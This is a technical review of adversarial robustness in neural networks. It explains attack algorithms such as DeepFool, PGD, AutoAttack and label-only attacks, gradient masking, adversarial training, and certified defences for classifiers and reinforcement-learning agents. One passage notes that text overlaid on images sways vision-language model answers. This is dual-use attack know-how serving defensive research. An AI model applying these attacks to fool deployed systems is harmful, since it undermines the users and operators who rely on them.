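| Straight at the nearest boundary point | 0.25 | 5 |
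| Straight at the boundary within a random 31-dimensional subspace | 2.5 | 50 |
| Along one random line, in whichever direction meets the boundary | 20.5 | 411 |
| A new random direction at every step | 20.5 | 169,000 |

The number of steps a random walk takes to cross varies widely. About 10% cross within 28,000 steps, and another 10% have not crossed after 4.8 million. The chance of crossing within 10,000 steps is about 0.6%.

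The figure of 169,000 is not a realistic prediction for an image classifier. By then the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.37 per coordinate, where the full range from darkest to brightest is 1. Many values would fall outside that range, and the picture would be hard to recognise. The walk has also gone 82 times as far as the nearest boundary point, and there is little reason to expect the boundary to be flat over that distance. The label may also change because the network no longer recognises anything in the picture. This happened under slightly stronger noise to the CIFAR-10 network that Lin and colleagues had trained only on clean images.

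The flat model's estimates are easier to trust early in the walk. After 1,000 steps, the noise is still below 0.03 per coordinate, and the estimated chance of a crossing is far below one in a billion.

After N random steps, the input's position has nearly the same distribution as if Gaussian noise with standard deviation s√(N/d) per coordinate had been added once. Tests that add noise once therefore also show how often the label will be wrong at a given step of a walk, but they miss labels that changed and then changed back before that step. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, raised the input noise on several small networks in increments of 0.01, up to the standard deviation of each input feature. They fitted the resulting error curves with the Gompertz function, which is S-shaped.

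### Fresh noise in every frame

If noise does not accumulate, each frame has the same chance of a flip, and the number of frames matters less than the size of the noise. With a flat boundary and d = 3,072, a random perturbation ten times as large as r has about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of crossing the boundary. At 30 camera frames a second, that is about one flip every 26 days. Doubling the noise would raise the rate to about one flip every 12 seconds.

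Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on trained networks in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained one network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used the gradient to look for a small perturbation that would change each image's label. For every image they could attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at one, two, five and ten times the size of the attack. Small attacks changed the label of most images, but even the largest random perturbations mostly failed to change it.

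Some of the random perturbations succeeded. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the shortest path to it, the chance of even one success in 2,000 random draws at ten times the attack's size would be about 3 in 100,000. The successes therefore suggest that some boundaries curve towards the image, or that the attack did not find the shortest path.

Sutton and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model. The inputs of each class lie in a ball of radius 1, the two centres are a distance 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but in many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies very close to any flat surface through its centre. Nearly every input is therefore about ε from the boundary and on the correct side.

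Their bounds imply that almost every input is correctly labelled and open to an attack of size 0.1 when inputs are spread evenly through the balls, ε = 0.05, and each input has 196,608 coordinates, as a 256 × 256 colour picture does. The bounds also imply that a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius 2.5 causes an error with probability at most 2 in a billion. They weaken if the inputs bunch together. With 3,072 coordinates, the accuracy bound gives no guarantee if the inputs are more than about 93 times as dense at some point as in an even spread. Real images are very unevenly spread, so the model is more useful for explaining the contrast between attacks and random perturbations than for providing numerical estimates.

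In the same model, a perturbation that pushes one input well past the boundary usually also changes the label of another input in the same class. With 3,072 coordinates and an even spread, the probability of this is at least 98% if the perturbation takes the first input more than 0.1 past the boundary. An attacker could therefore add one fixed perturbation to a whole stream of images, whereas random noise of the same size would have almost no effect.

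Adding large random noise during training did little to protect the networks of Sutton and colleagues from attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proved a bound for deep networks. The linear pieces of a ReLU network have flat faces, at most n on each piece if the network has n units. If the nearest face is at distance a, a random perturbation of size t leaves the label unchanged with a probability of at least

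1 − n × exp(−a²d/(2t²)).

The exponential term bounds the chance of crossing any one face, and multiplying by n accounts for all the faces. With 3,072 coordinates and 10,000 units, a perturbation of size 10a leaves the label unchanged at least 99.8% of the time. Beyond about 13a, the bound guarantees nothing.

The distance a is often much smaller than r, because most faces separate two linear pieces on which the network gives the same label. The bound may therefore cover only very small perturbations in a large network, whose input space has many faces. Kůrková also states that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, the type used in most of the image experiments above. Szegedy and co-authors conjectured early on that adversarial images are extremely rare but dense, like the fractions among the real numbers, so that some lie close to virtually every image. The theorem supports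 the claim of rarity but contradicts the claim of density for ReLU networks, since any input that is not on a face has a ball around it in which the label stays the same.

### Counting flips in natural sequences

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of natural changes. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, shifting an ImageNet image sideways by one pixel perturbs it by 0.05 × 388, or about 19. This is far outside the certified radii of 1 or 2 in the previous section, yet most people would not notice the change. The bound r/s is therefore of little use for such sequences.

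For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the flip probability, the share of comparisons in which the label changes. With m sequences of n frames each, it is

FP = (number of flips) / (m(n − 1)).

A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. This adjusts for some perturbations being harder than others. The mean flip rate is the average over ten kinds of perturbation. The table shows six of the ten for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The table's last column is the product of the other two.

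| Perturbation | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-50 flip rate | ResNet-50 flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Sideways slide | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Change of scale | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% |

At a rate of 4.8% per comparison, the label of a sliding picture flips about 1.5 times in 30 steps on average. This average can't be used to work out how many pictures keep their label throughout, because it would be the same if nearly every picture flipped once or twice or if a few flipped at almost every frame.

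These 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. Larger networks of the time were steadier. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0% and an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, while the larger ResNeXt-101 had rates of 43.2% and 21.0%. Comparisons could also depend on the measure used. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, slightly lowered the mean flip rate of the VGG-19 network but made its five most likely classes change order more.

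A defence called adversarial logit pairing cut the mean flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of the benchmark. This effect is harder to explain, because other researchers had already defeated the defence with stronger attacks. A method can therefore make a network much steadier under natural changes without reliably protecting it against worst-case ones.

In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested networks ranging from early designs to recent large ones on four benchmarks, including ImageNet-P. They concluded that robustness does not necessarily increase with model size or the amount of training data, and that large models gain very little robustness for their extra computation.

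Adjacent frames of real video can differ in ways that ImageNet-P leaves out. A program makes each ImageNet-P sequence from one still photograph, so an animal in it never turns its head or walks behind a tree. The survey also describes a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions, which combines pairs of effects such as fog and blur and varies their strength by a random walk. This walk moves through a few natural kinds of change, so the √d rule for random directions in pixel space does not apply.

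### Flips that leave accuracy almost unchanged

More recent studies apply similar tests to models that answer questions about images or operate software. They also distinguish flips in correctness from lost accuracy. If an input change turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right among n comparisons, correctness flips in (b + c)/n of them, but accuracy falls by only (b − c)/n.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their main experiments used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. They made each altered picture from the clean original, so the changes did not accumulate. Shifting the picture changed 6.2% of answers, and rotating it changed 12.2%.

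Wang, Sikka and colleagues (*GUI-Perturbed*, 2026) tested three open models with 7 billion weights that read a screenshot and an instruction and return the point to click. They altered the style of web pages, shrank the text or reduced the browser zoom to 70%. A flip here is a change between hitting and missing the right element, so a click that moves from one wrong button to another does not count. The table counts only changes between right and wrong, which puts both studies on the same scale.

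| Change | Comparisons | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flips in correctness | Net loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture shifted | 27,944 | 694 | 618 | 4.7% | 0.3 |
| Picture rotated | 6,986 | 390 | 262 | 9.3% | 1.8 |
| Web page restyled | 4,680 | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 |
| Web page text shrunk | 4,680 | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 |
| Web page at 70% zoom | 4,680 | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 |

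Restyling and zooming flip almost the same share of outcomes, but zooming lowers accuracy more than four times as much. The loss from zooming was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, against 1 of 12 for restyling and none for smaller text. Reporting only accuracy would therefore hide nearly all the instability that restyling causes, though a user would notice if the model clicked the right button before a redesign and the wrong one after it.

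Flips were more common when the instruction located the target by its position, as in "the button above" some other item. For GTA1, one of the three models, zooming flipped 10.3% of outcomes when the instruction named the target and 21.5% when it gave a position. Training another of the models further on altered screenshots did not improve its average accuracy with any mixture of alterations, and 25,000 examples did more harm than 6,500. The training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's weights, so a more thorough method might do better.

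In the vision-language results, flips are also unevenly distributed across images. Wani and colleagues shifted each image in eight ways. If every shift had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of images would have at least one flip. Only 16.8% did, so flips are concentrated in a minority of fragile images. Across all kinds of change, 37.6% of images had at least one flip and the rest had none. Multiplying the average flip rate by the length of a sequence would give a poor estimate of the number of flips for either group.

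Text placed over the picture had the largest effect. A message naming an answer other than the model's own changed 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random characters and 4.3% for an empty box of the same shape. Most of the effect therefore came from the message's content. Such a message is closer to an instruction hidden in the input than to a natural disturbance.

Larger models were not steadier in this study. Gemma-3 with 12 billion weights was more accurate than the version with 4 billion (53.0% against 47.0%), but a larger share of pictures had at least one flip (67.1% against 47.1%). For Qwen3-VL, this share rose from 37.6% at 2 billion weights to 47.6% at 4 billion, then fell to 39.7% at 8 billion. The steadiest model, a version of LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion weights, had a share of 19.9%, but its steadiness is of little use because it answered only 33.0% of questions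 correctly, not far above guessing among four options. All these models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the largest systems.

A model's internal representation can change substantially even when its answer doesn't. Wani and colleagues compared the vectors that a model's last layer produced before and after each perturbation. Shifts, rotations and changes of scale moved these vectors by less than 10% of the usual distance between the vectors of unrelated pictures, but overlaid messages moved them by 78% of that distance. Part of that movement may reflect different wording in freely generated answers. The gap in probability between the chosen answer and the next most likely one can also shrink while the answer stays the same. A model that gives the same answer after one change may therefore be closer to switching at the next, but these experiments tested only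 single changes, not sequences.

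## Iterative attacks: small steps chosen to change the output

A certified radius is a lower bound on r, the distance to the boundary, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.8 that changes the label, r is at most 0.8. Applying that perturbation in eight equal steps of size 0.1 changes the label by the eighth step at the latest. If the same input has a certified radius of 0.45, the minimum number of steps of this size needed to change its label is between five and eight. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

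*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes two searches an attacker can run. The first looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and so estimates r directly. The second looks for the perturbation within a fixed radius ε that raises the loss most. Researchers usually report the result of the second search as empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still labels correctly after the attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy because a stronger attack can only lower it, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

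The public leaderboard RobustBench gives a proven lower bound and an attack-based upper bound on robust accuracy for one small five-layer network. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network provably labels at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under any allowed perturbation, and it labels 32.64% correctly under the attack. The bounds differ by only 40 of the 10,000 test images. But this network labels only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly, and the leaderboard gives no proven bound for the far more accurate networks at the top.

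### DeepFool

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖². *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula repeatedly to nonlinear networks. It computes the score and its gradient at the current point and moves to where the boundary would be if the score were linear, repeating until the label changes. With many classes, it divides the logit gap to each rival class by the length of that gap's gradient and moves toward the class with the smallest ratio.

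In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. The table shows the steps for f(x) = x² − 2, where the sign of f gives the label, starting from x = 3.

| Iteration | x | f(x) | Slope | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1.167 |
| 1 | 1.833 | 1.361 | 3.667 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 1.462 | 0.138 | 2.924 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 1.415 | 0.002 | 2.830 | 0.001 |

The boundary is at √2 ≈ 1.414, so r is 1.586. The iterates get very close to the boundary but never cross it, because the curve bends upwards and each tangent reaches zero slightly before the curve does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. After three steps, this increases the total from 1.585 to 1.617 and moves x to 1.383, past the boundary. The resulting upper bound is 2% above r.

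The algorithm can also do much worse. If the search starts at x = 0.1, the slope is only 0.2, so the estimated distance is 1.99/0.2 = 9.95. The first step lands at 10.05, where the label is different, and the search stops there even though the boundary is only 1.31 from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, though it found very small ones in their experiments.

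For a CIFAR-10 network of the time, the average DeepFool perturbation was 2.3% of the length of the image vector. An older optimisation method gave 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave 12%. Part of that difference arose because the comparison used the same step size for every image, chosen so that the network misclassified 90% of them. The single step also changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary in Euclidean distance. Even so, a single gradient step estimates r poorly.

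### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within a fixed radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each update is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + s × sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each coordinate, so every pixel moves up or down by s. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

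The linear classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, shows the effect of the projection. The input (3, 1) has a score of 8 and an ℓ∞ distance to the boundary of about 1.14. With s = 0.5 and ε = 1.2, the first two steps reduce the score to 4.5 and then 1. The third step would take each coordinate 1.5 below its original value, but the projection limits the decrease to 1.2, and the score becomes −0.4. With ε = 1, the score is still 1 after the second step, and further steps don't reduce it.

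The loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the ball, and the starting point determines which one a run reaches. Attackers therefore restart PGD from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations and its final values clustered tightly, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss. The clustering is indirect evidence for this, since all the restarts use the same loss and could fail for the same reason.

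### Attacks that use only the label

Decision-based attacks need neither gradients nor logits. They start from an input that the classifier labels differently from the original, such as a picture of another class, and move it towards the original while keeping the label different. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, makes small random moves and keeps those that bring the picture closer without restoring the original label.

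In the linear example, an attacker could start at (0, 0), where the score is −5, and repeatedly halve the segment between that point and (3, 1). Ten queries locate the boundary crossing to within about 0.003. The crossing is 1.95 from (3, 1), while the nearest boundary point is 1.6 away. The attacker can then move along the boundary to reduce the distance further. Every point the attacker keeps has a different label from the original, so its distance from the original is a valid upper bound on r whenever the search stops. If the boundary is curved, the search may settle on a point that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest overall.

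### Size, iterations and queries

Only the final size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on r. The number of iterations measures how long the search took, and the number of queries is how many times the attacker ran the model, possibly several times per iteration. An attacker who has a copy of the network can do all the searching on that copy and then apply the finished perturbation all at once.

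Running more iterations of PGD within a fixed ball extends the search but doesn't raise the limit on the perturbation's size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 inside a ball of radius 8/255. A pixel could travel up to 20/255 in total but could never end more than 8/255 from its original value. In a decision-based attack, more iterations normally make the perturbation smaller.

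The iterations count as successive changes if the network is shown each intermediate picture in turn. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the step at which the label first became wrong during 20 steps of PGD. He trained one small network design in three ways on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and tested each version on 3,000 correctly labelled images. With ε = 0.1 (pixels range from 0 to 1), the version trained on clean images mostly failed at the first step. The version trained against attacks of radius 0.1 failed at widely varying steps. With the version trained at radius 0.2, many images were still labelled correctly after all 20 steps.

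These counts can't be converted directly into distances, because each run began at a random point where each pixel was up to 0.1 from its value in the clean picture. A single step moved each pixel by only 0.025, so failure at the first step doesn't mean that one step from the clean picture would have been enough.

Durgule also argues that the average loss along the path is a poor indicator of robustness, because the two networks trained against attacks ended with similar losses (0.388 and 0.440) but very different accuracies under attack at ε = 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%). However, the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%). The comparison mainly shows that behaviour at one radius does not predict behaviour at twice that radius.

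### Masked gradients

A network has masked gradients if they give an attacker no useful direction even though the boundary is near. Multiplying the linear classifier's weights and bias by 100 masks its gradients. The labels and the boundary stay the same, and (3, 1) is still 1.6 from the boundary, but its score rises to 800. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor. That probability is now about 10⁻³⁴⁷, too small for a standard 64-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD doesn't move and the classifier appears perfectly robust. DeepFool uses the score instead of the loss and still gets the right distance, 800/500 = 1.6.

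In exact arithmetic the scaling would not affect PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify rounding and underflow (numbers too small to store) as key reasons why PGD with cross-entropy overestimates robustness. Before computing the loss, they divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a constant chosen to minimise the error. They report that this produces stronger attacks than four existing losses on three image datasets.

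Masking has other causes, and attackers often need to adapt to each defence. The standard evaluation on RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three entries show how much it can miss. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has reached.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with a smooth substitute for the added operation when computing gradients |
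| Neural ODE block, added to an existing robust network | 71.28% | 64.20% | Perturbations computed on the existing network |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Mainly 30 restarts of a random search |

The top-ranked network has an accuracy of 73.71% without MeanSparse. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to add 1.57 points, but the adapted attack lowers the modified network's accuracy below the original's.

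### AutoAttack and the length of the search

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. It reduces the risk that researchers test a defence with an attack it happens to resist, or with poorly chosen settings. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. FAB looks for a small perturbation by stepping towards an estimated boundary, much as DeepFool does. Square is a random search that never uses gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. The table gives the computation per image, which Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) calculated in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. A forward pass runs the network, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

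| Attack | Iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD towards any wrong class | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| APGD towards nine chosen classes | 100 per class | 900 | 900 |
| FAB towards nine chosen classes | 100 per class | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The total is 9,727 passes. MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, needs only 1,900 because it chooses its nine target classes better. AutoAttack targets the incorrect classes with the largest logits. MALT instead ranks classes by their logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient, as DeepFool does, but only once, at the start. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on some others. In one case the successful target ranked only 52nd by logit.

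Even so, MALT's gain on the RobustBench leaderboard is tiny. For the top network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, it lowered the listed accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, or one image in 10,000. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes per image, so AutoAttack already tries them all. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, also matches AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that, on its own networks, the full AutoAttack changed no labels beyond those that APGD changed alone.

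For ordinary networks trained against attacks, longer or different searches seem to find very little more. They can find more when a defence masks gradients, as the 7-point drop for the Neural ODE network shows. RobustBench restricts entries that use randomness or run an optimisation as part of each prediction, because these features often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It also accepts attacks tailored to one defence, because new defences might otherwise adapt to AutoAttack.

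### Training against attacks

Adversarial training uses attacks to make a network more robust. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over weights of the average of [ max over ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + e) ].

For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a damaging perturbation e. An ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within ε could succeed. But PGD finds only some of the bad perturbations, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network will resist every attack within ε.

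Training against PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training, because every PGD step requires another gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with ten attack steps at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. Training with a single attack step takes less computation but can fail completely. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way ended with 75.43% accuracy on clean images, 94.22% against the single-step attack, 1.49% against ten steps of PGD and 0.00% against APGD. True worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged, so the 94.22% was itself a sign that something had gone wrong.

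Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that its fast training method collapsed in about half of runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, using a ResNet-18 network, perturbations of up to 8/255 and 100 passes through the training data. Under another strong attack, the method came within 0.1 points of a network trained with several attack steps. Four runs are not much evidence of reliability, since four runs without the safeguard would all avoid collapse about one time in 16.

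The protection also weakens quickly at larger radii, as it did for Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD was 46.95% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

### The best results and their limits

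As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was still the 73.71% accuracy under attack that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks their network first. The network labels 93.68% of clean images correctly, so about 20% of test images start with the right label but lose it within eight steps of one grey level per pixel. A network with ordinary training has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues is now listed at 44.04% under attack.

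Training the 2024 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million artificial images. To see what more compute could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had been too large for the amount of data they used. A network with 79 million weights scored about one point higher than one of these record holders, which had 267 million weights, using the same compute.

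The same formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments and assumes the training methods of the time. Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed, but nearly two years later no network had overtaken theirs on the leaderboard.

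The predicted ceiling may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified. The team classed 727 of them as invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. Without these images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%. If people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but it depends on that assumption and on the judgments of three people who knew the project.

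In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced something that looked like that class. Such an image is at most 8/255 from the boundary, but the new label may reasonably describe the changed picture. Under Petersen and Zech's definition, an image whose true class has changed is not an adversarial example.

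## Perturbations spread over time in agents and text generators

An attack on an image classifier ends once the label changes, but an agent's mistakes also affect what it observes later. A language model's mistakes affect its later inputs too, because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token is added to its input. A tiny perturbation that changes an early action or token can therefore lead to large changes in later inputs.

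### A budget for a whole episode

The budget B that Kumar and colleagues set covers a whole episode, which is one run of an agent from start to finish, such as one round of Pong. In symbols, the perturbations ε₁, ε₂, … must satisfy

‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ≤ B².

With a total ℓ2 budget of B = 1, an attacker can add a perturbation of size 0.1 to each of 100 observations, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. Ten steps of size 0.1 in the same direction on a single observation also exhaust the budget, because they add up to a perturbation of size 1. In general, the budget allows (B/s)² perturbations of size s on separate observations, but only B/s steps of that size in the same direction on one observation.

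A round of Pong lasts about 100 time steps, so B = 1 allows a perturbation of 0.1 on every frame. Each frame has 84 × 84 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes them all equally, each pixel changes by about 0.3 grey levels. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one frame can change each pixel by about three grey levels.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues propose policy smoothing, which adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent chooses an action. The ordinary smoothing proof does not carry over directly if we treat all the observations in an episode as one long input, because it requires the noise distributions around the clean and perturbed inputs to have the same shape.

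The proof fails if the attacker adapts to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent turns left whenever the noise in the first observation is large, and the attacker perturbs the second observation only if it sees that turn. The second perturbation then depends on the noise in the first observation, so the perturbed observations no longer follow a shifted copy of the original distribution.

Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by showing that adapting gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. In a two-step episode where the attacker spends the whole budget, the size of the first perturbation fixes the size of the second, whatever the noise turns out to be. The noise can still influence the second perturbation's direction, but Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the worst-case damage depends only on the perturbation's size. Kumar and colleagues can therefore treat the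 second perturbation's direction as fixed and merge it with the first. In a longer episode, repeating this from the last step back to the first leaves a single perturbation of size B in the first observation, which the ordinary proof covers.

If an outcome such as winning has probability p without an attack, its probability under any attack within the budget is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

An agent that wins 95% of rounds will therefore still win at least 87% if B is half of σ, 74% if B equals σ, and 36% if B is twice σ. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because in some games the win rate falls exactly to this bound. In one such game, the agent makes a single decision, based only on whether one coordinate of the first observation exceeds a threshold.

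A smoothed agent acts on one noisy observation at each step, whereas a smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of its input. The defence therefore needs almost no extra computation while the agent is acting. The guarantee describes how this randomised agent performs on average. Kumar and colleagues do the sampling beforehand, running 10,000 episodes to estimate the agent's performance without an attack.

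### Results in four games

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on one round of Pong, the video game Freeway, and two simple control problems. In Mountain Car, a car must build up enough momentum to climb a hill. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each time step the pole stays up, up to 200. The formula applies directly to Pong and Mountain Car, where the agent either succeeds or fails. For Cartpole, they bound the probability that the pole is still up at each time step and add up the bounds.

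In Pong and Cartpole, the average reward certified for smoothed agents under any attack was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under one practical attack. That attack used its perturbation budget only when a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. A similar attack on the smoothed agents reduced their reward much less than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose or because the attack was weak.

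The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. Each round is nearly independent of the one before, so a perturbation in one round has little effect on the next. The formula does not account for this, and its guarantee allows for a single perturbation ruining all later play. If an attacker has a budget of 0.5σ for each of 25 rounds, the total budget is √25 × 0.5σ = 2.5σ. An outcome that has a 95% probability without an attack then has a guaranteed probability of only 20%, compared with 87% for one round at 0.5σ. If the attacker's budget grows with the length of the episode, a fixed amount of noise eventually gives no useful guarantee.

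### Other certificates for agents

Earlier methods certify each action separately. If no perturbation exceeds the certified radius of its observation, the agent takes the same actions and earns the same reward as it would without an attack. A radius of 0.1 at each of 100 observations therefore covers perturbations with a joint size of up to 1, but only if the attacker spreads them evenly. The guarantee doesn't cover a single perturbation of 0.11, or any perturbation of an observation without a certificate. Certificates for unchanged actions also don't work for continuous actions, as in Mountain Car, because almost any perturbation changes the action slightly. Policy smoothing avoids both problems because it allows individual actions to change.

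Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, certify the total reward by bounding how far an attack can shift the probabilities of possible episodes, then using convex optimisation to find the lowest average reward within that bound. Their certified rewards were higher than those of policy smoothing at larger budgets, especially in Freeway, although the difference shrank as σ increased. In Cartpole, computing the reward bound for each budget took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.039.

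In theory, there is little room for such an improvement. In a one-step game where the reward falls steadily as one noisy coordinate rises, the worst case occurs for every score threshold at once, so no valid method that uses only the distribution of attack-free rewards can guarantee a higher average reward than policy smoothing. If both methods are valid, the gains must come from how they choose thresholds and allow for sampling error.

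*ReCePS* is more clearly useful for other kinds of budget. It covers ℓ1 budgets, in which the sizes of successive perturbations add up. If each perturbation changes one coordinate by 0.1, an ℓ1 budget of 1 runs out after ten observations instead of 100. It also covers attackers who can directly change a limited number of the agent's actions.

### Combining several noisy steps

In policy smoothing, the attacker adapts to the system. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, consider the opposite case, in which a classifier looks at the same input several times and uses each result to decide how to look next. Every look adds new Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σᵢ for the i-th. They prove that the certified radius is the same as for a single look with noise σ, where

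1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k².

Two looks with noise of 1 and 0.577, for example, are equivalent to one with noise of 0.5. Adapting between looks does not reduce the radius below what it would be if the classifier took the same noisy looks independently and averaged them.

The proof comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a randomised computation can reveal about its input. If a perturbed input produces nearly the same distribution of results as the original, the most likely label can't change. Each look adds the squared ratio of the perturbation's size to the noise. The same rule applies to policy smoothing, where the noise stays constant while the perturbation varies from step to step, so the sum is B²/σ².

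The main application is to ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel slightly. The first step uses a noisy copy of the image to compute a mask that fades out irrelevant parts. The second step needs less noise because changes to the faded pixels have little effect. If the mask keeps only a quarter of the pixels, the noise in the second step can be half as large for the same guarantee. Masking does not reduce the noise needed against Euclidean attacks, because the attacker could put the whole perturbation into the remaining pixels.

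On benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues designed to test adaptivity, the method raised ordinary accuracy by 1 to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so the benefit for general photographs is still small.

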